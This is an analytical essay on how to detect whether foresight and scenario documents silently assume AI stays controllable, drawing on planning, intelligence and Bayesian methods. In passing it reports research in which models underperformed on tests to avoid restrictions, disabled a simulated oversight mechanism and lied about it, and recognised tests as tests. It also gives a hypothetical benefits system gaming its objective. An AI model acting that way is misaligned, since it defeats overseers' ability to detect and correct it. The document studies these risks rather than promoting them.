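# Reading foresight documents for implicit assumptions that AI stays controllable

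## What foresight documents are and what it means to assume AI stays controllable

A foresight document is a published text that sets out possible futures in order to inform decisions. Governments, international bodies, consultancies and think tanks all write them, and the genre is loose. A trend outlook follows present developments a few years forward, a risk outlook collects things that could go wrong, and a scenario report describes several versions of the same future year. All of them now regularly cover artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the writers assume, without saying so, that AI systems will act as intended, or that people will notice and correct them when they do not. This assumption is the controllability premise. A careful reader can often find it from evidence such as the words the writers use for AI or the kinds of failure they leave out.

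### Scenarios and forecasts

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) illustrates the general form of a foresight document. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its five narratives of the world in 2030 with the UK's AI Security Institute and science ministry. In Slow Burn, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, developers neglect safety as they race one another, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. Contrasting futures like these, published together and meant to be used together, make up a scenario set. Scenario writers usually start from critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both important and uncertain. Each becomes an axis, a scale between two extreme outcomes, and the scenarios sit at different points along it.

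A forecaster, by contrast, claims that something will happen, ideally with a probability, and the claim can later be checked against events. GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios and insists that they are not predictions; the real 2030 may mix elements of all of them, or pass from one into another. It reasons that some uncertainties can't be reduced with more data or better calculation, and that planners facing them do better to ask how a policy would fare in several different worlds. The narratives therefore leave out any intervention by the UK government. A department can add its own plan to each one and look for where the plan fails, which planners call stress-testing.

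A scenario set cannot be wrong in the way a forecast can, since a year of fast progress does not refute Slow Burn. The set can still fail by leaving out a future that mattered. Whatever stays the same in every scenario works rather like a forecast, but one given without a probability or an argument. Some of these constants are explicit. GO-Science heads its key findings with the statement that AI capabilities will continue to increase, so a reader who doubts it knows what to dispute. Authors can treat the premise that AI stays controllable just as openly, by varying it across the scenarios, arguing for it, or declaring it and holding it fixed, but it becomes a problem when they leave it unstated.

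### Alignment, oversight and the ways AI does harm

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or operators intend. This definition involves a choice about whose intentions count, since a developer, an operator and the general public may want quite different things. In the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey of the science by 96 experts, misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions or values of any of these groups, depending on the context.

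An AI system may not do what its makers intend, mostly because they train its behaviour instead of writing it out line by line, and the system can learn the wrong lesson. Bengio described an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin at first appeared in one spot. When the researchers moved it, the system ignored the coin and went to the old spot, because going there had earned just as much reward in training as getting the coin. In another study, people short of time rated an AI system's summaries. The summaries became more convincing but less true, and often included made-up quotations that the raters took for real.

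The raters in that study were supposed to provide oversight, the means by which people notice and correct what an AI system does. Oversight can be a monitoring program, a human reviewer, an audit, an appeals process or an off switch. The raters missed the fault and, worse, rewarded it. Alignment and oversight are separate, but a weakness in one can damage the other.

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system that works as that person wants. For example, a chatbot that writes excellent scam letters for a fraudster is working as the fraudster wants. Malfunction is harm from an AI system acting in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the international survey, separates misuse from malfunction and adds a category of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs.

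Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This is close to the definition Bengio and colleagues used in 2025. They now write that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible", which makes cost an explicit part of the definition. Under the newer wording, a system that a country could switch off only by shutting down its banks would arguably count as a loss of control.

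Control can be lost in two ways. In the first, active loss of control, AI systems undermine the people in charge of them, for example by hiding their actions or making themselves hard to shut down. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for this: the systems must be capable of it, they must have a propensity to use their capabilities harmfully, and someone must have deployed them with the access and opportunity to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this combination is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. People who hold the last view assume that AI stays controllable, but they do so openly and for a reason, which is legitimate.

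In passive loss of control, as Bengio explained it, people hand important decisions to AI systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to supervise meaningfully, or they stop supervising because they trust the results and nobody requires them to check. This can happen without any resistance from the AI. Researchers have studied "automation bias", the habit of complacently accepting an automated system's recommendations. Competition adds to the pressure, since a company or government that keeps a person involved in every decision may fall behind a rival that does not.

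Readers who look only for AI systems that rebel will miss this second route, and the specialist literature does not always help them. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss part of the passive kind elsewhere, under risks to human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for both. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They say that, by this standard, the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. This definition is probably too broad for sorting foresight documents, because it would cover nearly every text about disruption. Their analysis of what control requires is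 more useful.

### Three claims inside one premise

Chin and colleagues argue that whoever wants to stay in control needs, among other things, subsystems whose goals fit their own and a working control loop. The loop consists of sensing what is going on, deciding what to do about it, and intervening. Apply this to AI systems and the controllability premise comes apart into three claims:

- AI systems do what their developers or operators intend.
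- When a system does not, people notice.
- Once people have noticed, they can correct it.

If the claim about intended behaviour is true, the premise holds whether or not the other two claims are true. If it is false, both of the others must be true, because a fault that nobody notices goes uncorrected and a fault that nobody can correct does its damage anyway. With A for acting as intended, N for noticing and C for correcting, the premise is "A, or else both N and C".

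Noticing errors and correcting them is harder than doing either alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator's staff notice 90% of serious errors and can correct 90% of those they notice. They would correct 81 of every 100 serious errors and let 19 through, even though each safeguard looks strong when described separately.

There are particular reasons to doubt that people would notice a problem. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests may be weak evidence of good behaviour in use. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about having done so. Because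 the instruction was extreme, the result shows that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them.

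Correction can fail for more ordinary reasons. A system may run so many of an organisation's daily operations that stopping it would be worse than tolerating its faults. The staff who used to do the work may have left. In these cases, passive loss of control causes harm even when everyone can see the problem.

A foresight document can depend on any one of these claims while its authors pay attention to the others. A document that says AI tutors will fit lessons to each child, with no mention of checks, relies on intended behaviour alone. One that promises yearly audits accepts that systems may go wrong, but assumes that auditors can recognise a fault and that an effective response will follow. One that relies on an off switch assumes that somebody will know when to use it.

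"Alignment is easy" and "control is easy" are therefore different assumptions. The first is that AI systems will seldom need correcting, and the second is that people will manage to correct them when they do. One can believe either without the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from the AI company's own models, treats the two separately. It argues that severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour and remains undiscovered is "very unlikely". For the case where such misalignment exists anyway, the report claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". So the company is considerably more confident that its models are aligned than that it could cope if they were not. Writing only that "AI will remain safe" would have hidden that difference. The report also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.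 This is a separate reason for reassurance, since a model might be harmless for now because it is unable to do much harm unseen.

### Why the premise is uncertain, and what depends on it

Two cases from the autumn of 2026 show how unsettled the question of control is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess was that it was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had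 done poorly on alignment tests because it was not always honest with users about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's model did not act as intended, but people noticed and held it back, whereas METR's doubts are about whether people would notice.

Suppose a ministry wants an AI system to decide housing benefit claims. It tests the plan against four scenarios, which differ in economic growth, the price of computing, the number of claimants and the public's trust in AI. In all four, the system applies the rules as the ministry wrote them. The plan saves money every time, so the ministry calls it robust and lets most of its caseworkers go.

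Now suppose that the developers trained the system to close files quickly, and that it has learned to reject people with irregular incomes because their files take longest. Few of them appeal, and the ministry's figures look excellent. A journalist discovers the problem two years later. By then the ministry has almost no staff left who can decide cases by hand, so it keeps the system running while it recruits. The ministry can regain control with manageable disruption, so this is not loss of control in the severe sense. But each of the three claims has failed, at least for a time, and nothing in the four scenarios indicated that this could happen.

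The ministry's test showed that the plan works across a range of economies and public moods, provided that control holds. The plan might also work if control fails, but the ministry didn't test that. This omission biased the advice. In a world where the system always works as intended, a caseworker who checks its decisions only adds cost, so the resulting advice was to remove the people who could have noticed the fault and corrected it.

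A blind spot in one ministry's planning is a local problem, but GO-Science wants its scenarios to serve as a shared baseline for the whole British government, and departments used the previous set widely. GO-Science made AI's controllability one of the things that vary across its scenarios. If it had instead assumed in every scenario, without saying so, that AI stays controllable, each department that started from the baseline could have carried the same gap into its own plans.

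## How an unstated assumption is inferred from a text

A reader can only infer an unstated assumption, by showing that a document's advice depends on it and that the authors never treat it as open to question. The inference can be wrong, but military planners, intelligence analysts, linguists and policy scholars have drawn similar ones for decades, and each group has a procedure that is useful for reading foresight documents.

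### Methods from four other fields

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed Assumption-Based Planning to test the US Army's long-range plans. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) call an assumption important if negating it would significantly change the plan. To find such assumptions, they start with the actions in the plan and ask what kind of world would make them sensible. The most revealing actions are those that planners could reasonably have rejected. For example, an army that puts attack ahead of defence is probably counting on something about its future enemies or its own strengths. A promise to train excellent soldiers reveals nothing, since no army would plan to train bad ones.

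Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in one Army document, eight of them implicit. One of the implicit ones was that America's long-range weapons would be effective. To support a finding like this, they recommend showing where the plan relies on the weapons, how it would suffer if they failed, and that it doesn't discuss what to do in that case. They call this a "weight-of-evidence" argument and warn that it is likely to be controversial. They also found that the Army expected to fight alongside foreign forces, but this assumption was not important in their sense, because the plan would be the same if the Army fought alone.

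Dewar, in a later book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing". He looked for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that future events could plausibly overturn them. For example, a plan to eat dinner on a restaurant patio depends on good weather, and it might rain. The method produces a list of the assumptions most likely to cause unpleasant surprises, together with warning signs to watch for and precautions to take. In late 2000 Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. The suggestion surprised him, and the market turned down before the company had fully considered it. Planners can evidently rely on an assumption without knowing they have made it.

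Intelligence analysts use a similar procedure on their own work. CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* recommends structured techniques, including the key assumptions check, because analysts work with incomplete, ambiguous information and the ordinary limits of the human mind. *Key Assumptions Check*, a short guide to the technique, explains that analysts write out their reasoning for everyone to see, list every premise that must be true for it to hold, stated or not, and challenge each one. The guide recommends doing this early, and again when a group has worked on an issue for so long that its views may have become fixed. Analysts can also ask a colleague what she meant, which the reader of a published report usually can't do.

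Linguists call information that a speaker's wording takes for granted a presupposition. For example, "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Presupposition*, 2011). Linguists check for a presupposition by turning the sentence into a denial or a question. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" and "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" both still imply that it once did. The same check works on a sentence such as "Regulators' ability to correct faulty AI systems will reassure the public". Saying that this ability will not reassure the public still implies that regulators have it.

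This method precisely links an assumption to particular words. But a writer can cancel a presupposition by adding to the denial, as in: "Regulators' ability to correct faulty AI systems will not reassure the public, because they have no such ability." The reader therefore has to check the surrounding text too. The larger limitation is that many assumptions are not marked by any particular word. "Hospitals will use AI to plan treatments" does not presuppose that the AI can be controlled, but a health ministry's plan based on that sentence may depend on it completely.

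The political scientist Carol Bacchi developed a method called "What's the problem represented to be?", in which the reader works backwards from a proposal to the problem it implies. *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach* (Bacchi, Bletsas and Beasley, 2012) gives the example of a policy that offers women training to improve their chances of promotion, which implies that lack of training is what holds them back. The reader then asks what assumptions support this picture, what it leaves unexamined, and whether one could think about the problem differently. If a report's only proposals about AI are subsidies for companies that adopt it and courses for workers, the report implies that slow adoption and missing skills are the problem and that the behaviour of the AI systems is not.

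Dahl, in *Discursive policy analysis (WPR) and the politics of need interpretation*, warns users of Bacchi's method that they have to find silences by working out how a document's authors constructed the problem, because a checklist of what is missing cannot reveal them. The warning applies here because anyone can list subjects that a report does not mention, and a reader looking for one subject will often find it missing. The reader must also show that the missing subject matters to the report's advice.

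### Four ways a document can treat the premise

The premise that AI stays controllable can have one of four statuses in a document, and identifying each one requires different evidence from the text. The examples in the table are invented.

| Status | What the reader must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Varied | At least one scenario in which control fails, with the consequences worked out | "In the third scenario, AI controllers hide faults from the grid's engineers, and blackouts follow." |
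| Argued for | A reason to expect control to hold, which a critic could dispute | "Staff will catch serious errors, because they will recheck every tenth decision by hand." |
| Declared and held fixed | An explicit statement that the authors assume control, with no reason attached | "We assume throughout that AI systems follow their operators' instructions." |
| Unstated | Advice that depends on control, and none of the above anywhere in the document | "AI will run the grid, so operators can close their control rooms." |

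Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes a document that does vary the assumption that AI stays controllable. Anthropic's statement of its views on AI safety considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make AI systems safe. In the pessimistic scenario, safety may be an insoluble problem, and Anthropic says its research would then aim to convince other people that it is insoluble. A document varies the assumption if it works out the consequences in this way, but not if it only mentions "rogue AI" in a text box that has no effect on any scenario or recommendation.

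A stated assumption may come from the authors or from whoever commissioned them. Dewar and colleagues separate assumptions that planners choose from those that a superior imposes, such as an instruction to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Either way, the reader can see the assumption and dispute it.

A document has an unstated assumption that AI stays controllable only if some of its advice depends on that premise and a search of the whole document, including annexes, finds no scenario, argument or declaration that addresses it. If the advice would be the same whether or not control held, the premise is not an assumption of the document, however little the document discusses AI going wrong.

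The premise contains three claims, about intended behaviour, noticing faults and correcting them, and a document can treat each differently. In one scenario, for example, an AI system might start cheating its users and be shut down by engineers the same afternoon. This scenario varies intended behaviour, but people still notice and correct the fault. If all the other scenarios go well too, the premise as a whole holds in every scenario, and a reader who counted this one as variation would overstate how much the document varies the premise.

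### The negation test

To find out whether a document depends on an unstated assumption, the reader supposes that the assumption is false and checks which conclusions and recommendations still hold. This negation test differs from the one in linguistics, where a sentence is negated to see which of its presuppositions remain.

This invented recommendation could appear in an outlook on public utilities: "By 2032, water companies should let AI systems control chemical dosing at treatment works and should end night shifts there, because the systems respond to changes in water quality faster than staff do. Companies should also replace their oldest sensors, many of which give false readings."

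1. Separate the recommendations and put the stated reason beside each. There are three: AI dosing and an end to night shifts, both because AI responds faster, and new sensors, because the old ones give false readings.
2. Suppose that the AI systems do not act as intended, and make the failure specific. Say the developers rewarded the dosing system for saving chemicals, and it has learned to use too little at hours when nobody samples the water. The failure should be modest and plausible. A catastrophe that would ruin any plan reveals nothing about this one.
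3. Look for anything in the text that would let people notice the fault and correct it. If both were possible, the premise would still hold in spite of the misbehaving system. The outlook mentions no sampling, no alarm and no manual control.
4. Suppose that noticing or correction fails as well, and change nothing else. This takes little imagination, since the recommendation itself sends the night staff home.
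5. Return to each recommendation. Ending night shifts no longer follows, because a system that quickly gives the wrong dose is no substitute for staff. AI dosing has lost its stated reason too, at least without supervision. The advice about sensors still stands, and better sensors might even expose the fault.

Two of the three recommendations therefore depend on the premise. Suppose the plan also stated that a laboratory will test the water every two hours, day and night, and that an engineer on call can restore manual dosing within ten minutes. The misbehaving system would then do much less damage to the plan. A reader might doubt that the engineer would arrive in time, but the plan would now state what it relies on, and the premise would be argued for instead of unstated.

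The test can establish only that the recommendation loses the support the document gives it, a limit that philosophers of argument have debated at length. Norris and Ennis hold that no unstated assumption is logically necessary to an argument, and *Necessary Assumptions* (1999) quotes them in order to disagree. The water outlook shows why one might agree with them, since its recommendation could rest on a reason that wasn't printed, perhaps that the savings on wages justify some bad water. The test is still usually enough, because a water company that follows the advice has only the printed reasons to go on.

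Nearly every plan also depends on trivial assumptions, such as that the treatment works will still be standing in 2032. Dewar's second condition, vulnerability, excludes these from the exercise. The controllability premise is worth testing because there is current evidence against each of its three claims.

### What silence is worth

The negation test identifies what the advice depends on, but not whether the authors took control for granted or had doubts that they left out. To judge that, the reader has to interpret silence. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", a horse disappears from a stable at night, the dog does not bark, and Sherlock Holmes concludes that the dog knew the thief. Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, points out that the dog could have been asleep, drugged, or busy eating. Holmes's inference therefore depends on how good his grounds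 are for thinking that the dog would have barked at a stranger.

Duncan also reports strict conditions for arguments from silence, which John Lange took from handbooks for historians. A surviving document's author must have meant to list every event of a certain kind, and must have been unable to overlook the event in question. Few foresight documents meet these conditions, because hardly any are meant to list everything that could go wrong with AI, so their silence is evidence of varying strength.

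Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the degree explicit. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, use its odds form. Applied to the controllability premise, it reads:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if the authors took control for granted) ÷ P(silence if they did not)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, silence is not evidence either way. The classic example is Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small to see from Earth, so people would have no evidence of it whether or not it was there.

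If a short report on AI and jobs doesn't mention control, a reader can estimate how likely it is that its authors assumed AI would stay controllable. The probabilities here are only illustrative. If they did assume it, the chance that they would not mention control is 0.9. If they did not, they would still probably leave it out of a few pages on employment, so that chance is 0.6. The omission therefore multiplies the odds that they assumed it by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which moves a reader who started at 50% to 60%. For a long report on human-level AI, the same two chances might be 0.9 and 0.1, because authors who considered control an open question would almost certainly discuss it at that length. The omission then multiplies the odds by 9 and moves the reader from 50% to 90%.

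The starting point matters too. A reader who begins at 20% reaches only 27% after the jobs report and 69% after the long one. In the jobs report, a mention would be more informative than silence. The probability of a mention is 0.1 if the report takes control for granted and 0.4 if it does not, so a mention would cut the odds to a quarter of their previous value.

A study by Hua and Belfield, summarised by Convergence Analysis, is an example of weak silence. They asked how well the European Union could enforce competition law as AI develops. They varied five factors: which inputs matter most to progress, how fast AI develops, how capable the systems are, how many developers there are, and what kind of developers they are and how they relate to each other. They did not vary whether the systems do what their operators intend, but they would probably have left that question out of a paper on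 competition law whatever they thought about it.

Readers will tend to underestimate how likely a foresight document is to be silent about control even if its authors don't assume that AI stays controllable. Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out three questions that the philosopher Timothy McGrew devised for historical sources: whether the author would have noticed the fact, whether an author who noticed it would have recorded it, and whether the record would have survived for us to find. For a foresight document, the corresponding questions are whether authors with an open mind about control would have seen that it bears on their subject, whether they would have written about it, and whether the passage would have survived editing and caught the reader's attention.

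The chance of a visible mention is the product of the three chances. Even if each is 0.9, the product is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The chance of silence is then about 0.27, and the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.27, or roughly 3.3. To reach the ninefold increase, each of the three chances would have to be about 0.97. The long report in the example is therefore close to the best case, and most silences are probably much weaker evidence.

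An omission is even weaker evidence when the reader knows the text only through someone else's account. Milstead examines a Victorian argument that the early bishop Papias did not know certain gospels, since the historian Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned them. The argument has six steps, and if each has a probability of 0.6, it raises an initial belief of 50% to barely 51%. Someone who reads only the executive summary of a scenario report, or a newspaper's account of it, is in a similar position.

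Young and colleagues had 325 people read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The participants drew stronger conclusions from the silence of a finance minister than from that of a junior member of parliament, who might simply not know. Ignorance can explain silence when the question is what a source privately knows, but it does not weaken the inference that a foresight document assumes AI stays controllable. Authors who have never heard of alignment, and therefore plan as if AI will always obey, have taken control for granted without noticing. The inference is weaker if the silence could be due to a narrow brief, a strict page limit, a companion volume on safety, or a client who asked for the safety chapter to be cut.

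Duncan doubts that anyone can put numbers on such arguments. Bayes' rule needs probabilities as inputs, and for Paul of Tarsus or a dog in a stable, only an expert's judgement can supply them. This is a fair objection to any exact result. The odds form is still useful for comparing cases, because it requires the reader to estimate how likely the silence would be if the author did not hold the assumption, a step people easily skip. A reader can make that estimate less arbitrary by checking how often authors who have written elsewhere that AI may escape control mention that risk in documents of similar length and purpose.

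### Why the signs cannot simply be multiplied

A reader of a foresight document can consider four signs: how the authors describe AI, whom they blame for harm, which uncertainties they vary, and what they leave out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each sign appears in 90% of documents whose authors took control for granted and in 30% of the others. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying the four ratios gives 81, which would take a reader from even odds to near certainty.

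The multiplication is valid only if, within each group of documents, the presence of one sign makes the others no more likely. That is hardly ever true. If a labour ministry commissions a report on productivity, the report will probably describe AI as a tool, blame employers or workers for any harm, vary economic growth across its scenarios, and leave out failures of oversight. The commission alone can produce all four signs, whether or not the authors assumed that AI stays controllable.

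Suppose a reader checks for four signs that a document's authors took control for granted. Among documents whose authors did not, 30% show the first sign, and each later sign appears in 80% of the documents that show all the earlier ones. Among documents whose authors did, the figure is 90% at every step. The first sign then multiplies the odds that the authors took control for granted by 3, and each later sign multiplies them by only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Together the four signs raise the odds about 4.3 times, so a reader who started at 50% should end at about 81%.

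An expert witness made the same mistake in the British trial of Sally Clark, who was accused of killing her two baby sons. He put the chance of a cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,500 and multiplied the figure by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two (Dawid 2008). This treats the deaths as independent, though brothers share genes and a home. Fenton, writing on probability in legal cases, says that evidence with several dependent parts calls for a Bayesian network, a model of which facts influence which others. Nobody has the data to build a good one for foresight documents. A reader can instead ask how surprising each further sign would be, given the signs already found, if the authors had not assumed that AI stays controllable. Evidence from outside the text, such as the terms of the commission or an interview with an author, is often more informative than another sign from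 the text.

### What a text assumes and what its authors believe

People often plan on the basis of things they do not believe. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) calls this acceptance, which means treating a proposition as true for some reason, whether or not one believes it. A court presumes that the accused is innocent, and a planner may assume something in order to prepare for a contingency. Two guests at a party can talk about "the man drinking a martini" when both know that his glass contains water, because the phrase picks out the right man. Similarly, an economist writing an outlook on wages may worry a good deal about AI escaping control and still write as though it will not, because the subject is wages.

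Dewar and colleagues divide implicit assumptions into those that planners have not recognised and those that they have suppressed. One Army document assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years, and they classed this assumption as suppressed. An outside reader may be unable to tell a suppressed assumption from an unrecognised one.

Scholars disagree about whether a reader should ask about intentions. Bacchi, in *WPR and "intentionality"*, sets aside policymakers' motives and studies what can be said within the body of knowledge that surrounds a policy. Helgesson, a philosopher who has tried to define implicit assumptions, holds that a critical reader needs to consider the author's intentions as well. Bacchi's approach usually suits foresight documents better, because committees write most of them and there may be no single intention to recover. It is also sufficient for most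 purposes. A water company that ends night shifts on an outlook's advice bears the same risk whether the people who wrote it were naive, cautious about their brief, or privately alarmed. A reader can defend the claim that the advice depends on AI acting as intended from the text alone, but would have to ask the writers whether they believe it will.

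## How the document describes AI: tool, assistant, worker or agent

The quickest of the four signs to check is how a document describes AI. If it always describes AI as a tool that people use, it leaves no room for a system that does something else. People plan for a hammer that might break or injure someone, but not for one with its own aims. Authors who think of AI in the same way will probably never ask whether it acts as intended, because they consider only the user's intentions.

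### Subjects, objects and verbs

The check needs only a search function and some patience.

1. Collect the sentences about AI from the scenarios and the recommendations. Search for other names too, such as "algorithms", "models", "agents" and "digital workers".
2. Note who acts in each sentence. AI is the object in "Hospitals deploy AI" and the subject in "AI reads the scans". In "AI will be deployed in hospitals", AI is the grammatical subject, but people do the deploying, so AI counts as the object.
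3. List the verbs. "Harness", "deploy", "adopt" and "unlock" describe things people do to AI, while "summarise", "decide" and "conceal" describe things AI does.
4. Wherever AI acts, ask who wanted the action. The answer is usually a user, an employer or a government. The reader is looking for a sentence where the answer is nobody.

The phrases in this table are invented, in the style of a government outlook and a consultancy outlook.

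| Outlook | Phrase | Who acts | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | "We will harness AI to raise productivity" | People | The government |
| Government | "AI will be adopted across the courts by 2030" | People | The government |
| Government | "AI drafts replies for busy officials" | AI | The officials |
| Government | "AI may wrongly reject people with unusual names" | AI | Nobody |
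| Consultancy | "Leaders must onboard their digital employees" | People | The leaders |
| Consultancy | "Agents will negotiate with suppliers overnight" | AI | The company |
| Consultancy | "Digital employees will settle claims from start to finish" | AI | The company |

AI acts in two of the four government phrases and in two of the three from the consultancy. The consultancy's agents do only what the company wanted, whereas the officials have at least imagined a malfunction. Asking who wanted each action is therefore more informative than counting how often AI is the grammatical subject, which would suggest that the consultants had thought harder about what AI might do. Even so, one sentence about a malfunction doesn't change the status of the premise unless the malfunction also appears in a scenario or a recommendation.

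Some sentences make AI the actor only as a figure of speech. "AI will transform retail" means that shopkeepers will change their shops, so the reader can leave it out when counting sentences that describe AI as an agent. Other sentences assume control through their choice of verb. "Regulators must keep control of AI" implies that regulators have control now.

### Whether AI can remain a tool

If AI could only ever be a tool, describing it as one would be accurate and would reveal nothing about a document's assumptions. People have argued about this since at least 2012, when Holden Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, would not recommend a group concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that the group seemed to assume such an AI would be an agent.

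Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores several routes and displays the best, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. He reduced the difference between tools and agents to two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action, A, would maximise some quantity, P, given the existing data, D. A tool then reports the calculation to the user, while an agent carries out A. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the action can choose to build the tool. It may still misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. Most of the safety comes from the user's chance to notice and correct a mistake before anything happens.

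Gwern Branwen, an essayist, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would lose out to agents, partly because the person who approves each action is slow. Suppose a trading program and its human supervisor each take half the time needed for a decision. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the overall speed as long as the supervisor stays.

As an AI program gets faster, removing its human supervisor speeds up decisions by a larger factor, so the pressure to remove the supervisor grows. Suppose a decision takes 100 seconds, 50 for the program and 50 for the supervisor. Removing the supervisor would make decisions twice as fast. If the program then becomes ten times faster, a decision takes 55 seconds, 50 of them for the supervisor, and removing the supervisor would make decisions 11 times as fast.

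Branwen found the same pattern in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

His other argument is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem or which experiment to run will often reach better answers than one that takes its data as given. An agent can also choose only to report, so in principle it can match any tool, provided it has learned when acting doesn't help. Branwen also doubted that Google Maps is as passive as it looks, because drivers follow its directions without checking them and together can make traffic worse.

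Branwen has turned out to be right on the commercial question. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, by the campaigners at If Anyone Builds It, points out that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. This refutes Karnofsky's expectation that tools would be the normal form of advanced AI, but not his claim that they would be safer. The argument from speed explains why people hand decisions over to AI systems, but not why a system would go beyond what they handed over.

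In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed comprehensive AI services, a way to have very capable AI, including agents, without a single machine that pursues its own plans. His model case is translation. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but each job has a beginning and an end, and none requires a strategy for the future of the world. Some services would develop new ones, with people guiding the work, and developers could test each product thoroughly before release. Agents would be one kind of product among many. Drexler expected little demand for agents that rewrite themselves, because a system of services could already provide whatever they offered. He also thought that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI, which is close to the opposite of Branwen's view.

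A foresight document that describes AI as a collection of services may therefore have a serious theory behind it. But Drexler attached conditions to the theory, such as bounded tasks and human guidance, and he left open how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in a large system of services. He also warned that such services could help people build dangerous agents. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. If a document uses his picture of AI but leaves out his conditions, it lacks his reasons for expecting AI to stay controllable.

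### "AI as Normal Technology": control argued for openly

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest recent case for treating AI as a tool. They call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". Electricity was a "normal" technology in their sense, and it changed almost everything over several decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they set out to correct the misreading that "normal" means trivial.

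Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe loss of control as happening in two steps. Growing capabilities first give AI systems more power, and the powerful systems then escape control. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, tend to think the first step is unavoidable, so they try to align the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop AI systems from acquiring that much power.

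They think this is feasible because they don't expect AI systems to be more capable, in any way that matters, than people using AI. They made two testable predictions: that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their methods of control lie between trusting an aligned system completely and having a person approve everything it does. They reject requiring approval for every action for much the same reason as Branwen: the person starts approving actions without checking them, or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system at a set threshold, and actions that people can reverse. Their methods also include "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives each system access only to what its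 task requires.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies will use these methods because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulators can step in where the market fails. Their evidence comes from self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They admit that social media went differently, since it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

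The document predicts that organisations will discover misaligned systems in minor jobs before giving them major ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would not get a more important task. A system might behave well only until it had enough power to stop pretending, but the document treats such deception as an engineering problem and says AI can help detect it.

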